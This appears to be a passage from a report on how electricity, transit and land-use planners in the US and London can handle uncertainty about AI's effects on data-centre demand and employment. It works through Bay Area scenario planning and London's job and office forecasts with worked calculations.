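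Whether the stochastic plan is cheaper than building for everything depends on the value assigned to unsupplied electricity. With wrong probabilities, the plan saves $17.2 million a year in investment but leaves 1,084 megawatt-hours unsupplied, so it is cheaper only if each of those megawatt-hours is valued at less than about $15,800. Britain's electricity system operator used a higher value, £17,000. A planner using that value would choose a larger stochastic plan, and Dong and colleagues found that such plans approach building for everything as the value rises. The case against strict screening is much stronger, because a few large shortages cost far more than the lines.

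On a second test network, with 24 points and data centres of 200 megawatts, the plan designed around the worst combination of projects left an average of 113 megawatt-hours unsupplied, against 692 for the plan that built for every project. An extra data centre can shift the flow of power and relieve a crowded line, so the worst case may be one where some projects don't open.

The study's main weakness for AI is its assumption that each data centre opens or fails independently. With seven projects at 50 per cent each, the chance that none opens is then less than 1 per cent. If all seven depend on the same AI boom, that chance could be as high as 50 per cent. Duplicate requests link projects in the opposite way, because a company that builds at one site abandons the others. Dong and colleagues leave linked projects to later research. Until that is done, planners could add one future in which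 every project fails and another in which they all open, and see how much weight either would need to change the plan.

### Building ahead or holding back

Long lead times are the first reason to build ahead. New gas turbines take five to seven years to arrive, according to Crosier and colleagues, so a utility that waits for a shortage before ordering one will be short of power for years. Calvin Butler, the chief executive of Exelon, America's largest utility, has warned that some regions could face rolling blackouts as soon as 2027. Exelon earns a return on what it builds, so his warning should be treated with some caution, but PJM's auction results also point to a shortage.

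Other customers may use power plants that data centres no longer need. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that American electricity use will rise by close to 2 per cent a year to 2030, more than twice the rate of the past decade, as electric vehicles, air conditioning and heat pumps add to demand from data centres. Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report* projects that global use will nearly double by 2050.

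How quickly other customers absorb the spare capacity depends on how fast their demand grows. Suppose data centres using 10 GW close in a region where everyone else uses 66 GW. If other demand grows by 3 per cent a year, it absorbs the spare capacity in just under five years. At 1 per cent a year, it takes 14 years. Assuming the faster rate is risky, because the IEA does not expect electricity demand in the European Union to return to its 2021 level before 2028.

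Location also affects how easily power infrastructure can be reused. Parts of Manhattan use as much power per square mile as a large AI campus, but that demand comes from thousands of customers. If the only customer at a rural campus leaves, the local lines and substation may have no other use. A power station with good connections to the wider grid is much easier to reuse.

The case for restraint is strongest where customers would pay for a mistake and cheaper measures are available. More than 2,500 GW of projects worldwide are waiting for a grid connection, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026). The agency estimates that new technology and better rules could connect up to 1,600 GW of them. Utilities should generally try these measures first, since they take less time than building a new line and leave less to write off if AI demand is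 lower than expected.

Utilities should still prepare for new demand before they are certain it will come. A utility can buy a real option by securing land, permits and a place in the queue for turbines before it commits to a plant. It can strengthen lines that several possible data centres and a growing town would all use. If a plant serves one campus, the utility should require the customer to pay the unrecovered cost if the customer leaves. If the data centre can't wait, the utility could connect it on interruptible terms and use two or three years of meter readings to decide how much more to build.

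## Transit and roads

A transit agency can't require commuters to keep riding the way a utility can require a data centre to sign a contract to pay for power for 12 years, so the public covers the loss if passengers stop riding. Transport planners therefore depend heavily on forecasts of how many people will work and where. Planners in the San Francisco Bay Area tested their forecasts against three futures in 2018 and 2019, one of which included heavy automation, and have since adopted a new plan that runs to 2050.

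Two public bodies write that plan, which covers nine counties and more than 7.5 million people. The Metropolitan Transportation Commission (MTC) is responsible for transport, and the Association of Bay Area Governments (ABAG) represents the cities and counties. State and federal rules require them to update the plan every four years.

### Horizon's three futures

The region's earlier plans asked residents which pattern of development they preferred, and every pattern had the same growth in jobs and population. The two agencies changed the question in 2018 with an exercise called Horizon. MTC and ABAG's *Futures Final Report* (2020) describes a search for policies and projects that would work under very different conditions. The agencies developed 11 futures with the help of outside experts, then chose three. Each future combined 24 outside forces, including these:

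| Assumption for 2050 | Rising Tides, Falling Fortunes | Clean and Green | Back to the Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| US population growth a year | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| US job growth a year | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| US productivity growth a year | 1.6% | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| Share of workers telecommuting | 15% | 30% | 6% |
| Self-driving share of vehicles | 10% | 95% | 75% |
| Cost of driving a mile | $0.20 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
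| Sea-level rise | 3 feet | 1 foot | 2 feet |

In the scenario "Rising Tides, Falling Fortunes", tariffs and tight immigration limits slow the economy, and driverless cars fall short of expectations. In "Back to the Future", the economy booms and cheap driverless cars let people live farther from thriving city centres. "Clean and Green" begins with a federal carbon tax. Firms respond to high taxes and new regulations by automating more jobs, which raises productivity but leaves fewer openings for people without degrees.

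Of the Horizon futures, Clean and Green comes closest to one in which AI displaces workers. Its growth rates, compounded over the 35 years from 2015, give the United States 15 per cent more jobs and 28 per cent more people, so there are about 10 per cent fewer jobs per person. That is slightly less than the 12 per cent drop in the "gradual exit" future in the table of five employment futures, where participation falls from 62.6 to 55 per cent. No Horizon future comes near the 27 per cent drop of a mass exit.

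The agencies also included a magnitude 7.0 earthquake on the Hayward fault in 2035 in all three futures. Nobody can know when the next big earthquake will happen, but choosing a date let planners test how the region would recover. Planners could test a sudden loss of jobs in the same way, by adding one in 2040 to futures that otherwise differ.

### The 2019 paper on AI and jobs

MTC and ABAG's Horizon paper *The Future of Jobs* (2019) put 36 per cent of the region's workers at high risk of automation, 19 per cent at medium risk and 45 per cent at low risk. The groups most at risk were people in routine jobs, people with little formal education and Hispanic workers.

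The paper correctly predicted that AI would take on financial analysis, legal research and news writing. But it placed the greatest risk in the largely suburban and rural counties north of San Francisco, and predicted that automation would more often help workers in San Francisco and Silicon Valley, where many people work in science, engineering and design. The exposure studies of 2026 reverse much of that geography and place San Francisco among the most exposed parts of the country. A planner who had used the 2019 paper to decide which train lines might lose commuters would probably have chosen the wrong lines.

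The proposed remedies depend less on geography and would still make sense if office workers turned out to need them. They include a state fund to retrain displaced workers, insurance against lower wages in a new job, protection for industrial land, and a universal basic income if automation disrupted jobs on a very large scale.

### What the tests found

The agencies used three computer models in sequence. An economic model projected jobs and population, a land-use model placed homes and workplaces, and a travel model estimated how people would get around. Staff first ran the region's existing plan through each future to see where it fell short. They then put together 35 strategies (policies or investments), eight from the existing plan and 27 new, and ran the models again. They assumed $225 billion of new revenue in the two richer futures but only $75 billion in Rising Tides, Falling Fortunes,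 so that future got a cheaper package.

This table gives the share of all daily trips in 2050, with the result under the existing plan followed by the result with the revised package:

| Type of trip | 2015 | Rising Tides, Falling Fortunes | Clean and Green | Back to the Future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 79% | 74%, then 68% | 66%, then 58% | 75%, then 70% |
| Walking, cycling and scooters | 14% | 15%, then 21% | 18%, then 25% | 16%, then 21% |
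| Transit | 6% | 8%, then 8% | 10%, then 10% | 7%, then 7% |
| Avoided by telecommuting | 1% | 3%, then 3% | 6%, then 6% | 2%, then 2% |

In each of the two richer futures, the new strategies included more than $100 billion of transit construction, yet transit's share of trips did not change. MTC and ABAG called the ridership result disappointing. Outside conditions had a much larger effect. In Clean and Green, transit's share rose from 6 to 10 per cent before the region had built any of the new projects, mainly because the cost of driving doubled.

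The investment relieved crowding on many busy routes, but not all. In the Clean and Green scenario, more frequent trains on BART, the regional railway, attracted another 100,000 riders a day, so crowding fell only slightly. In Santa Clara County, planners doubled the frequency of light rail by splitting two-car trains into single cars. Ridership grew while the number of cars stayed the same, so the trains became more crowded.

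Walking, cycling and scooters gained the most, at much lower cost than transit. The agencies took the size of that effect from academic studies, so the result depends on whether those studies apply across the Bay Area.

Tolls and alternatives to driving helped cut the distance driven by about 10 per cent in Clean and Green and 5 per cent in Back to the Future. Tolls did less in Back to the Future, the boom scenario, because driving was so cheap that even an extra 15 cents a mile raised its cost only slightly above the 2019 level. In Clean and Green, people travelled fewer miles by car than in 2015 despite 3 million more residents, but empty driverless cars covered another 60 million miles a day, cancelling out the reduction.

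Horizon can't show how job losses alone would affect transit. Its Clean and Green future has more automation, but it also has more telecommuting, more self-driving cars and a doubled cost of driving, and these affect transit in opposite directions. Staff ran extra tests on individual strategies, but they didn't vary the outside forces within each future separately. Horizon also tested only three combinations of forces, compared with 10,000 in the Sacramento study.

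Residents and elected officials can discuss three stories at a workshop, but few would attend a workshop about 10,000 model runs. Planners could use stories for public discussion and a larger set of model runs to look for combinations that the stories miss.

### An early test from the pandemic

The agencies published Horizon's final report in January 2020. Within months, daily transit ridership had fallen from nearly 2 million to 250,000, according to the October 2025 draft of the next plan (MTC and ABAG, 2025). The draft also reports that nearly 27 per cent of the workforce worked from home in 2023, up from 11 per cent before the pandemic.

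Horizon's range for telecommuting, 6 to 30 per cent, therefore included the actual rate, which came 27 years early. The figures may not be directly comparable, because Horizon described 6 per cent as only marginally above the rate at the time, whereas the later draft gives a pre-pandemic rate of 11 per cent. Different survey questions can produce such gaps. Someone who works from home only on Fridays counts towards the total if a survey asks about days worked, but not if it asks how people usually get to work.

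The agencies had also changed their minds about which future would have more remote work. MTC and ABAG's *Futures Interim Report* (2019) put the telecommuting share at 15 per cent in Back to the Future and 10 per cent in Rising Tides, Falling Fortunes. Ten months later, the agencies put the shares at 6 and 15 per cent, respectively. Either version is plausible, since a booming economy might bring people into offices or pay for the technology that lets them stay at home. For the same reason, a planner should be reluctant to assume that fast AI progress always comes with high office attendance, or always with low.

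Horizon did not prepare the region for empty trains, although its range for telecommuting was good. Transit's share of trips and the population both grew in all three futures, so planners set out to solve crowding. In the future with the most telecommuting, transit trips more than doubled because expensive driving and 3 million new residents outweighed the lost commutes. No future combined high telecommuting with slow population growth and cheap driving, a combination that would have been much worse for transit.

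### What reached the 2026 plan

MTC and ABAG used Horizon in their next plan, *Plan Bay Area 2050* (2021), and wrote in its introductory letter that Horizon's work fed into the plan's recommendations. The successor, Plan Bay Area 2050+, is a more limited update. ABAG adopted it on 19 March 2026 and MTC on 25 March, according to the agencies' *Final Plan Bay Area 2050+* (2026).

The draft says the region could see four changes by 2050: steady rates of working from home, less demand for new office space, more self-driving vehicles and two feet of permanent sea-level rise. Local News Matters (2026) reported that the final version kept all four. The list includes self-driving vehicles, which use AI, but not AI's effect on employment.

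MTC and ABAG's *Plan Bay Area 2050+* (2023) uses a November 2023 forecast that projects growth from 4,154,000 jobs in 2025 to 5,436,000 in 2050, with above-average growth in technology and in professional and managerial services. The document does not mention AI, although many jobs in these sectors are office jobs that AI could change or replace.

MTC and ABAG cut their forecast of the Bay Area's 2050 population by 744,000 after the 2020 census and the pandemic, but raised their jobs forecast by 26,000. The region would therefore have about 0.57 jobs per resident in 2050, up from 0.54 in 2025. The agencies expect more second jobs and self-employment, so the number of jobs can grow faster than the number of workers. By contrast, the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expect a smaller share of American adults to be working or looking for work by 2050.

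Lower expected productivity also raised the jobs forecast. The calculation starts from national forecasts of output and productivity, and in simplified form it is:

jobs = total output ÷ output per job

The OECD estimates imply that AI would raise output per job by 4 to 14 per cent over ten years. If it did and total output stayed the same, the region would have roughly 210,000 to 660,000 fewer jobs than the plan expects. But total output would probably grow, and if it grew as fast as output per job, no jobs would disappear. The forecast therefore depends on how much more people buy when AI makes things cheaper to produce, and economists disagree about that.

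The agencies had reasonable grounds for leaving the forecast mostly unchanged. MTC explains that a limited update let them keep working on the previous plan's strategies, while a complete revision would have taken staff away from that work. There was also little evidence in November 2023 of how generative AI would affect employment, though there was much more by the time the agencies adopted the plan. A four-year cycle lets planners correct old assumptions only if they reexamine them.

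### The plan's jobs under five AI futures

A rough calculation shows how much the omission could matter. Suppose the plan's forecast represents the future in which AI disappoints, and the other employment futures change the number of jobs in the Bay Area by the same proportion as national participation:

| Future | Bay Area jobs in 2050 | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI disappoints | 5.44 million | +1.28 million |
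| Fast AI, most people still work | 5.62 million | +1.47 million |
| Fast AI, gradual exit | 5.07 million | +0.91 million |
| Fast AI, mass exit | 4.19 million | +0.04 million |
| Late break | 4.19 million, down from 5.08 million in 2040 | +0.04 million |

In a gradual exit, the region still gains more than 900,000 jobs, so most of the plan's transport projects would probably still have passengers. A mass exit would eliminate almost all the growth the region is planning for. The late break is harder on transit agencies, because they could spend the 2030s expanding to serve 900,000 extra jobs, only for the region to lose nearly as many in the 2040s.

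The Bay Area may not follow the national pattern. It has many of the companies that make AI, which could bring in more jobs, but it also has an unusually large number of exposed office workers. The table also holds population constant, whereas the agencies' economic model links it to the demand for labour, with more people moving in when employment grows strongly (MTC and ABAG, *Plan Bay Area 2050 Regional Growth Forecast*, 2020). A large loss of jobs would therefore also reduce the number of residents, and with it the demand for homes and non-work trips.

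The plan treats working from home as a major outside force, but changes in employment could affect commuting almost as much, so planners have little reason to test one without the other. With 5.44 million jobs, Horizon's telecommuting range of 6 to 30 per cent means that 3.8 to 5.1 million jobs are done away from home, a spread of 1.3 million. If 27 per cent of people work from home, the range of employment futures puts that number at 3.1 to 4.1 million, a spread of 1 million.

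### Objections to the forecast

In December 2025, before the agencies adopted the plan, Neighborhoods United SF (2025), a coalition of neighbourhood and merchant groups, objected that the forecasts did not include possible job losses from AI or fully account for empty offices and remote work. The coalition pointed out that the agencies expected the population to grow by 24.1 per cent from 2025 to 2050, while California's Department of Finance expected 6.4 per cent.

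The coalition has an interest in a lower forecast, which would put less pressure on its neighbourhoods to accept new buildings, but its criticism about AI is fair. Its proposal to use the state's forecasting methods would do little to fix the problem, because the state's population figure is also a single baseline. Replacing one central forecast with another would not show how transit would perform if AI displaced many workers.

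The two population forecasts also differ for an ordinary reason. The agencies assume that the plan's housing policies will work and that Bay Area house prices will gradually return to their 2001 level relative to the rest of the country, which would attract more residents. The state assumes no such change in policy. Determining how much of the growth depends on cheaper housing and how much on jobs would require a forecast for each.

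Marin County, just north of San Francisco, has asked for realistic and transparent growth assumptions in the next edition, Plan Bay Area 2060. The agencies could respond by publishing two or three employment forecasts and testing their existing plan against each, as they did in Horizon.

### Money and the projects in the plan

Forecasts of jobs and ridership also affect which projects the region can include in its plan. Federal law requires the plan's transport spending to match the revenue the agencies expect through 2050. Fewer passengers mean less fare income, and a weaker economy can reduce the taxes that support transit. Planners then have to find new money, run fewer trains or remove projects.

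Expected transit revenue has already fallen without any AI shock. MTC cites "significant reductions in anticipated transit revenues through 2050" and changes in commuting since the pandemic among its reasons for rethinking the region's transit strategies. It also supported a state law that allowed a regional vote on new transit funding.

A revenue forecast based on 5.4 million jobs could therefore lead the region to start projects it can't afford to operate. Some of the plan's transit strategies are riskier in this way than others, because an agency can cut extra trains on an existing line within months but can't undo a new tunnel.

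Some of Horizon's responses to automation remain in the 2026 plan. The draft's 35 strategies include protection for industrial land, job training and a statewide guaranteed income, all of which resemble proposals in the 2019 paper. These would help residents who lose their jobs, but a transit agency would still need its own plan for lower ridership.

### Scoring AI as a source of uncertainty

The National Academies' 2026 guide lists sources of uncertainty for US transport agencies to consider, including vehicle automation, telework, online shopping, electric vehicles and where households and firms choose to locate. It does not list AI's effect on employment.

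An agency could put AI under "economic change", one of the broader entries in the guide's admittedly incomplete list. Under that entry, the guide warns that errors in employment forecasts often make traffic forecasts inaccurate, and suggests testing projects against a range of growth assumptions. But an agency that tests only slightly faster and slower growth would miss a future in which the economy booms while fewer people work.

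The guide provides a score sheet for deciding which topics deserve attention. Planners rate ten statements from 1, for strong disagreement, to 5, for strong agreement. Half the statements concern the topic's potential for disruption, such as whether it could make current investments ineffective and whether the agency has any control over it. Most planners would probably score AI's effect on jobs well above the cut-off of 15 points out of 25. The other half concern uncertainty, and two planners could plausibly answer them like this:

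| Statement about AI's effect on jobs | New to the subject | Follows it closely |
|---|---|---|
| I know little about it | 4 | 1 |
| I rarely hear about it | 2 | 1 |
| My organisation lacks the data, staff or resources to understand it | 4 | 4 |
| Others have not researched its effects on transport well | 4 | 3 |
| It has not yet started to affect my organisation's mission | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 13 |

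The newcomer's score puts AI among the topics an agency should research and regularly reassess. The better-informed planner's score puts it among the topics the guide describes as understood, which mainly need resources. The sheet measures how familiar people are with a topic, not how much experts disagree about it, so the planner's score doesn't reflect that they may have read dozens of forecasts and found that they disagree completely.

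An agency can fix this by replacing the statement about rarely hearing of the topic with "experts disagree about its effects". If the better-informed planner gives the new statement a 5, the total rises from 13 to 17, which moves AI into the group for regular reassessment. The guide also recommends that colleagues fill in the sheet separately and discuss their answers, which could reveal the same problem.

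### Britain's common scenarios

Britain's Department for Transport gives planners a standard set of futures to test alongside the central forecast. It issued an updated toolkit on uncertainty in May 2026 and plans to revise the scenarios themselves. There are seven:

- High Economy, with faster growth in population, employment and productivity
- Low Economy, with slower growth in all three
- Regional, with more of the growth outside London and the South East
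- Behavioural Change, in which people travel less because they work and shop online
- Technology, in which self-driving and electric vehicles spread quickly and people drive more
- Vehicle-Led Decarbonisation, in which electric cars spread quickly and are cheap to run
- Mode-Balanced Decarbonisation, in which electric cars spread but more people also walk, cycle or use public transport

A common set of scenarios makes it easier to compare a bypass in Cornwall with a tramway in Leeds, and it stops promoters from devising scenarios that favour their projects. Several of the scenarios cover some of AI's possible effects. The Technology scenario includes self-driving cars, and the Behavioural Change scenario includes remote work. None combines rapid productivity growth with a large fall in employment.

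Low Economy is a poor substitute for that combination. It reduces the number of commuters, but it also makes people poorer, which lowers the value that an appraisal gives to each hour they save. AI could reduce the number of commuters while making the country richer. Suppose 7 per cent fewer people commute, as in a gradual exit, but AI adds one percentage point a year to income growth for 20 years, leaving incomes 22 per cent higher. If the value of time rises in line with income, the time saved on a commuter line is worth more in total:

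0.93 × 1.22 = 1.13, an increase of 13 per cent

The line would look better in a cost-benefit analysis even with emptier trains and possibly lower fare income. The people who still commute may also not be the ones whose incomes have risen. When the department revises its scenarios, it could add one with high productivity and low employment, and ask promoters to report passenger numbers and fare income under that scenario as well as the value of the time saved.

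## Housing, offices and city plans

City planners use job forecasts to decide how much land to set aside for offices, warehouses and homes. London is a useful case because one body, the Greater London Authority, forecasts jobs, studies AI and plans land use. The authority, which the Mayor leads, published job projections in March 2026, a study of workers' exposure to AI in April, and evidence from the Mayor's AI and Jobs Taskforce in July. It also published *The Draft London Plan* (2026) in July, which would guide building until 2047. An independent examination will follow in 2027, with adoption expected in early 2028, according to BCO's *The Draft London plan 2026* (2026), a note from the office industry's trade body.

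### How London reaches 7.3 million jobs

Chen (2026), in *London labour market projections (2024-based update)*, expects jobs in London to grow from 6.4 million in 2024 to 7.3 million in 2050, a rise of 869,000. Like the Bay Area's forecast, the projection derives jobs from output and productivity:

growth in jobs = growth in output − growth in output per job

For output, Chen follows Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, and assumes growth of about 2 per cent a year in the 2030s, slowing to 1.7 per cent by 2050. For output per job, Chen combines the 2.8 per cent a year that London achieved from 1981 to 2007 with the fall of 0.3 per cent a year from 2008 to 2023:

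0.55 × 2.8 − 0.45 × 0.3 = 1.4 per cent a year

That leaves about half a percentage point a year for jobs. Because this forecast is a small difference between two larger numbers, a modest error in either can eliminate the growth. If AI raised output per job by an extra 1.3 points a year for a decade, the top of the OECD's range, while total output stayed on Chen's path, London would have no more jobs in 2050 than in 2024. As in the Bay Area, higher output would probably save some of the forecast jobs, but even half the effect would lower the 2050 forecast by about 450,000 jobs.

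Chen writes that AI could transform the mix of sectors and jobs, but that a model built on past trends is "not designed to predict these types of impacts". The sensitivity tests vary other things:

| Test | What varies | Jobs in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulations | Random swings in output per job | 6.4 to 8.3 million in six out of ten |
| Past economic cycles | Growth in output and productivity, copied from four periods since 1979 | 6.4 to 10.2 million |
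| Output growth | 0.2 points a year lower or 0.3 points higher | 6.9 to 7.8 million |

The repeat of 1979–1990 is the closest to an AI boom. Output and productivity grow fast, Londoners get richer, and the city has about as many jobs as today. The simulations also show a roughly one-in-five chance of fewer jobs than in 2024. So although none of Chen's tests is about AI, they cover much of what AI might do to the total number of jobs.

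### What the authority found about AI

A month later, Dwan-O Reilly (2026) estimated in *London’s workforce exposure to generative artificial intelligence* that 46 per cent of London's workers are in occupations where generative AI could automate some tasks, compared with 38 per cent across the UK. The estimate uses scores from the UN's International Labour Organization. About 6 per cent of workers are in the highest group, where current AI could do most of their tasks, and another 14 per cent are in the group below.

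The authority's study ranks information technology, finance and professional services among the most exposed sectors. Chen expects professional, scientific, technical and property firms to add 373,000 jobs by 2050, and information and communication firms to add 164,000, so much of the growth the authority expects in London is in highly exposed sectors. If those two groups stopped growing, London would gain about 330,000 jobs instead of 869,000.

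The two studies are compatible, because Dwan-O Reilly found that employers were mostly changing tasks within jobs, with little evidence of staff cuts. GLA Economics' *Summary of evidence considered by the Mayor's AI and Jobs Taskforce* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. A survey of employers for the taskforce found that recruitment of junior staff was broadly stable. But freelance designers, writers and photographers reported fewer commissions, which job totals can easily miss. According to the same summary, about 600,000 Londoners work in occupations that are highly exposed to AI and whose workers have fewer resources or routes into other work. Many of them are in lower-paid clerical jobs.

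The taskforce proposed a London AI Early Action System, which would combine official statistics with job adverts, employers' reports and local knowledge. Planners could use the same data as signposts for office demand. However, the taskforce's other proposals concern workplace practice and routes into work, and none of them links the data to decisions about land.

### What reached the draft plan

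The plan uses the job projections directly. In the plan's chapter on the economy, the Greater London Authority writes, without mentioning AI, that professional and property firms will grow most and that London will therefore continue to need prime offices.

*London Economic Uses* (2026), by the consultancy Arup, converts the projected jobs into floorspace. It estimates that London will need about 5 million more square metres of offices by 2050, and warns that the figure is sensitive to job growth and to the space each worker has. But its employment scenarios come from the narrowest of Chen's tests, the one that varies output growth, and even the lowest scenario adds 500,000 jobs.

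| Land use | What the draft provides for | How AI enters |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | 558,000 in ten years | Not part of the case for the target |
| Offices | More prime space in central London | Not part of the demand forecast |
| Warehouses | 270 more hectares by 2036 and 520 by 2050 | Automation reduces the land each warehouse needs |
| Data centres | Suitable sites that boroughs identify | As an industry that needs land and power |

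AI therefore influences land forecasts most directly in warehousing. Arup puts the extra land at 510 hectares if warehouses become much more efficient, 690 under its central assumption and 1,020 if they use land poorly. According to the planning consultancy Lichfields, the underlying demand is calculated by applying today's ratio of floorspace to spending and output. If AI made London richer with fewer workers, this method would forecast more warehouses while the need for offices fell.

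The authority acknowledges that demand for data centres is very uncertain, asks boroughs to keep reassessing their sites, and encourages designs that owners can upgrade or reuse. The launch statement, *Mayor publishes streamlined draft London Plan*, presents AI as an industry that will need space. *London Plan publication and statutory consultation* lists the housing crisis, the pandemic, new national policy and political uncertainty as the main changes since the last plan in 2021, but does not mention AI among them.

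The taskforce's evidence appeared too late to shape the draft, and the April study included no estimate of job losses to put into a model. But planners could have asked Arup how much office space London would need if its most exposed sectors shrank.

### If the job forecast is wrong

A rough version of that test applies the five employment futures to London in the same way as to the Bay Area, and assumes that each job gained or lost changes office demand by 5.8 square metres, the ratio of Arup's floorspace to Chen's jobs.

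| Future | Jobs in 2050 | Change from 2024 | Change in office space needed, square metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI disappoints | 7.3 million | +870,000 | +5.0 million |
| Fast AI, most people still work | 7.5 million | +1.1 million | +6.4 million |
| Fast AI, gradual exit | 6.8 million | +380,000 | +2.2 million |
| Fast AI, mass exit | 5.6 million | −790,000 | −4.5 million |
| Late break | 5.6 million, down from 7.0 million in 2040 | −790,000 | −4.5 million, after +3.3 million by 2040 |

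Arup's lowest scenario would need about 2.9 million square metres at the same ratio, so the tested range almost covers a gradual exit. A mass exit is far outside that range, and would probably be worse for offices than the table suggests because office jobs would be lost first.

Attendance could change these figures a lot. The draft mentions an assumption of 10 square metres per office worker, with 66 per cent of staff present at the midweek peak. If attendance rose to 80 per cent and each person present had the same space, a firm could cut its staff by about a sixth and still fill its building. Conversely, office space in central London and around Canary Wharf fell from 17.6 million square metres in 2019 to 16.2 million in 2023, while London's job total passed its pre-pandemic level, according to the Greater London Authority's *London Plan evidence* (2026).

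The draft does give planners some room to respond. It asks for commercial buildings with adaptable layouts and supports turning surplus commercial space in town centres into homes. For warehouses, it sets benchmarks instead of fixed targets, which the planning consultancy Turley (2026) thinks should help boroughs respond to the market. Office sites in central London and around Canary Wharf could hold another 705,000 jobs, more than the 447,000 projected there, so the authority could prepare some of these sites for either offices or homes and still have room for all the growth it expects.

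The office policies state no job total or vacancy rate at which the authority would stop seeking more offices. The area around Canary Wharf shows why such a trigger would help. Chen expects jobs there to grow by 31 per cent, about twice the rate for central London, yet 16.3 per cent of Docklands office space was vacant in 2026. At least two in five jobs in the area are in finance, professional services or property.

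### What respondents raised

The office and business groups treated AI mainly as a user of land. The BCO listed space for AI clusters among the issues for its members to consider. The *Member Briefing* from BusinessLDN, a lobby group for London firms, welcomed the new policy on data centres and argued that a return to in-person work was raising demand for good offices. Neither group raised the possibility that AI would reduce the number of office workers.

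In *Clearer rules required for London's data centre boom* (2026), a committee of the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the Mayor, called for clearer guidance for councils facing complicated data-centre applications. The danger to jobs got attention elsewhere. Wright (2026) reports in *Can London get the best of AI* that the Mayor's policy chief discussed AI's potential and challenges at a conference in November, a month after the consultation closed.

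### Why housing is usually safer

London could end up with far fewer residents than expected and still need more homes than it is building. The government estimates the need at 84,884 homes a year. The Greater London Authority's *Overview of the Plan and Good Growth objectives* (2026) gives a target that works out at 55,800 a year, because the authority thinks builders can't deliver more in the first decade. The London Assembly Housing Committee's *Housing Committee response to Draft London Plan 2026 consultation* (2026) reports much less actual construction, with 5,547 private homes started in 2025 and 9,366 affordable homes started with the authority's support in 2025–26.

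| | Homes a year | Share of the government's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Government's assessed need | 84,884 | 100% |
| Draft plan's target | 55,800 | 66% |
| Recent starts | About 14,900 | 18% |

London's housing need could therefore fall by a third before the target exceeded it, and by four fifths before the city was starting enough homes to meet it. None of the employment scenarios in the table implies a comparable shortage of offices, some of which are already empty.

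Developers also commit money to homes in much smaller amounts. A builder with land for 600 flats can finish one block of 100, see how they sell and postpone the next. Unlike half a tunnel, the first block is usable without the rest.

A flat built for a bank analyst could also house a nurse, a retired couple or someone who works for a company in another city. If prices fall, adults who share homes may get places of their own. In a city of 9 million people, a fall in average household size from 2.5 to 2.4 would create demand for 150,000 more homes.

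### Where that argument fails

A housing shortage doesn't guarantee that people can afford new homes. The authority says weak demand for new homes at market prices is one reason schemes are stalling. Deputy Mayor Jules Pipe told the Assembly's committee that meeting the target would take an economic upturn, a much larger budget for affordable housing and sustained investment in public transport. AI could affect all three. Private developers have to include affordable homes in larger schemes, so if redundancies put off private buyers, developers may start fewer affordable homes too.

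Towns that depend on one office industry have less protection. Suppose an insurer employs 6,000 residents of a town with 40,000 homes, AI replaces half of them, and half of those households move away. The town then has 1,500 empty homes. London's housing target calls for that many every ten days, but if the town normally builds 400 a year, they equal nearly four years of construction. Shops and schools also lose customers and pupils.

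Lenders can lose money even where every home stays occupied. A couple who earn £45,000 each might buy a £450,000 house with a £405,000 loan over 30 years at 5 per cent. Repayments take 29 per cent of their joint pay, but 58 per cent if one of them loses a job. If many of their neighbours work in the same occupation and prices fall by a fifth, the house is worth £360,000, less than the loan. After a forced sale another family will live there, but the lender still loses money. A bank, or a pension fund that owns rented flats, should therefore check how many of its borrowers or tenants rely on similar jobs, because a citywide housing forecast won't show this.

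Housing that depends on rail projects is also exposed to their risks. The authority links more than 60,000 future homes to an extension of the Underground's Bakerloo line, over 25,000 to a new orbital railway in west London, and over 30,000 to better suburban services in the south. If a fall in commuting weakened the case for these projects, the homes could lose the transport that makes their sites suitable.

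### Turning offices into homes

Converting empty offices into flats can do more to keep an office district active than to end a housing shortage. If each flat takes 90 square metres, including corridors and stairs, converting the tenth of central London's office space that is now vacant would produce about 18,000 homes, or four months of the housing target. Converting the 4.5 million square metres left surplus by a mass exit would produce about 50,000, less than a year's target.

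Many buildings also convert badly. Wide office floors leave the middle far from any window, and builders have to add kitchens, bathrooms and pipes throughout. The cost means that an office building usually has to lose much of its value before conversion pays. In this invented example, a block of 9,000 square metres could become 100 flats:

| £ million | Flats sell for | Conversion costs | Most a developer can pay for the block | Value as offices | Likely result |
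|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offices in demand | 50 | 28 | 22 | 45 | Stays as offices |
| Offices empty, home prices hold | 50 | 28 | 22 | 15 | Becomes homes |
| Offices empty, home prices fall 20% | 40 | 28 | 12 | 15 | Stays empty |

The last case is the difficult one for AI planning, because the job losses that empty the offices may also leave fewer people able to buy the flats. Designing the block for conversion from the start would help most here. If level floors, closer windows and spare space for pipes cut the cost to £22 million, a developer could pay £18 million and the conversion would go ahead. The draft's policy on adaptable buildings covers only space that can switch between commercial uses, and a floor that suits a clinic or a gym may still make dark flats.

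### Flexible zoning and phased land

National rules already let an owner switch between offices, shops, clinics and other uses in a broad commercial class. They also offer a simplified route from that class to housing, which the draft encourages boroughs to close in selected places. The draft divides central London into core areas, where offices and other business or cultural uses have priority, and mixed areas, where more housing is allowed beside them. In both, an owner who wants to remove business or cultural space generally has to show that it is obsolete or has no reasonable prospect of use, unless the borough has already allocated the site for housing.

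The property industry wants these limits. Commercial News Media's *Tackling central London’s outdated office stock could unlock £84bn economic boost* reports the argument that small conversions can gradually erode a business district, and that authorities should track total floorspace and require evidence of a sustained lack of demand. Owners of modern offices gain when office space is scarce, but the argument has merit. A block is hard to turn back into offices once a hundred households have bought flats in it, so a council that had approved mass conversion in 2020 could have regretted it.

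A borough could keep both choices open by agreeing a trigger in advance. For example, it might move a district from core to mixed if vacancy stays above 15 per cent for two years and firms there are giving up their leases. Until then it could allow temporary uses such as studios, which the draft already supports in town centres.

Phased release serves a similar purpose for undeveloped land. BusinessLDN reports that, under the draft, 10 per cent of new development is expected to come from the green belt, the protected land around the city, starting in the fourth year. Boroughs that give up industrial land for homes should replace it first. The authority has also identified capacity for at least 850,000 homes but set targets for only 558,000, which it promises to raise as more sites become deliverable. It has not promised to lower them, which is reasonable given the housing shortage, but a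 similar approach would be hard to defend for offices.

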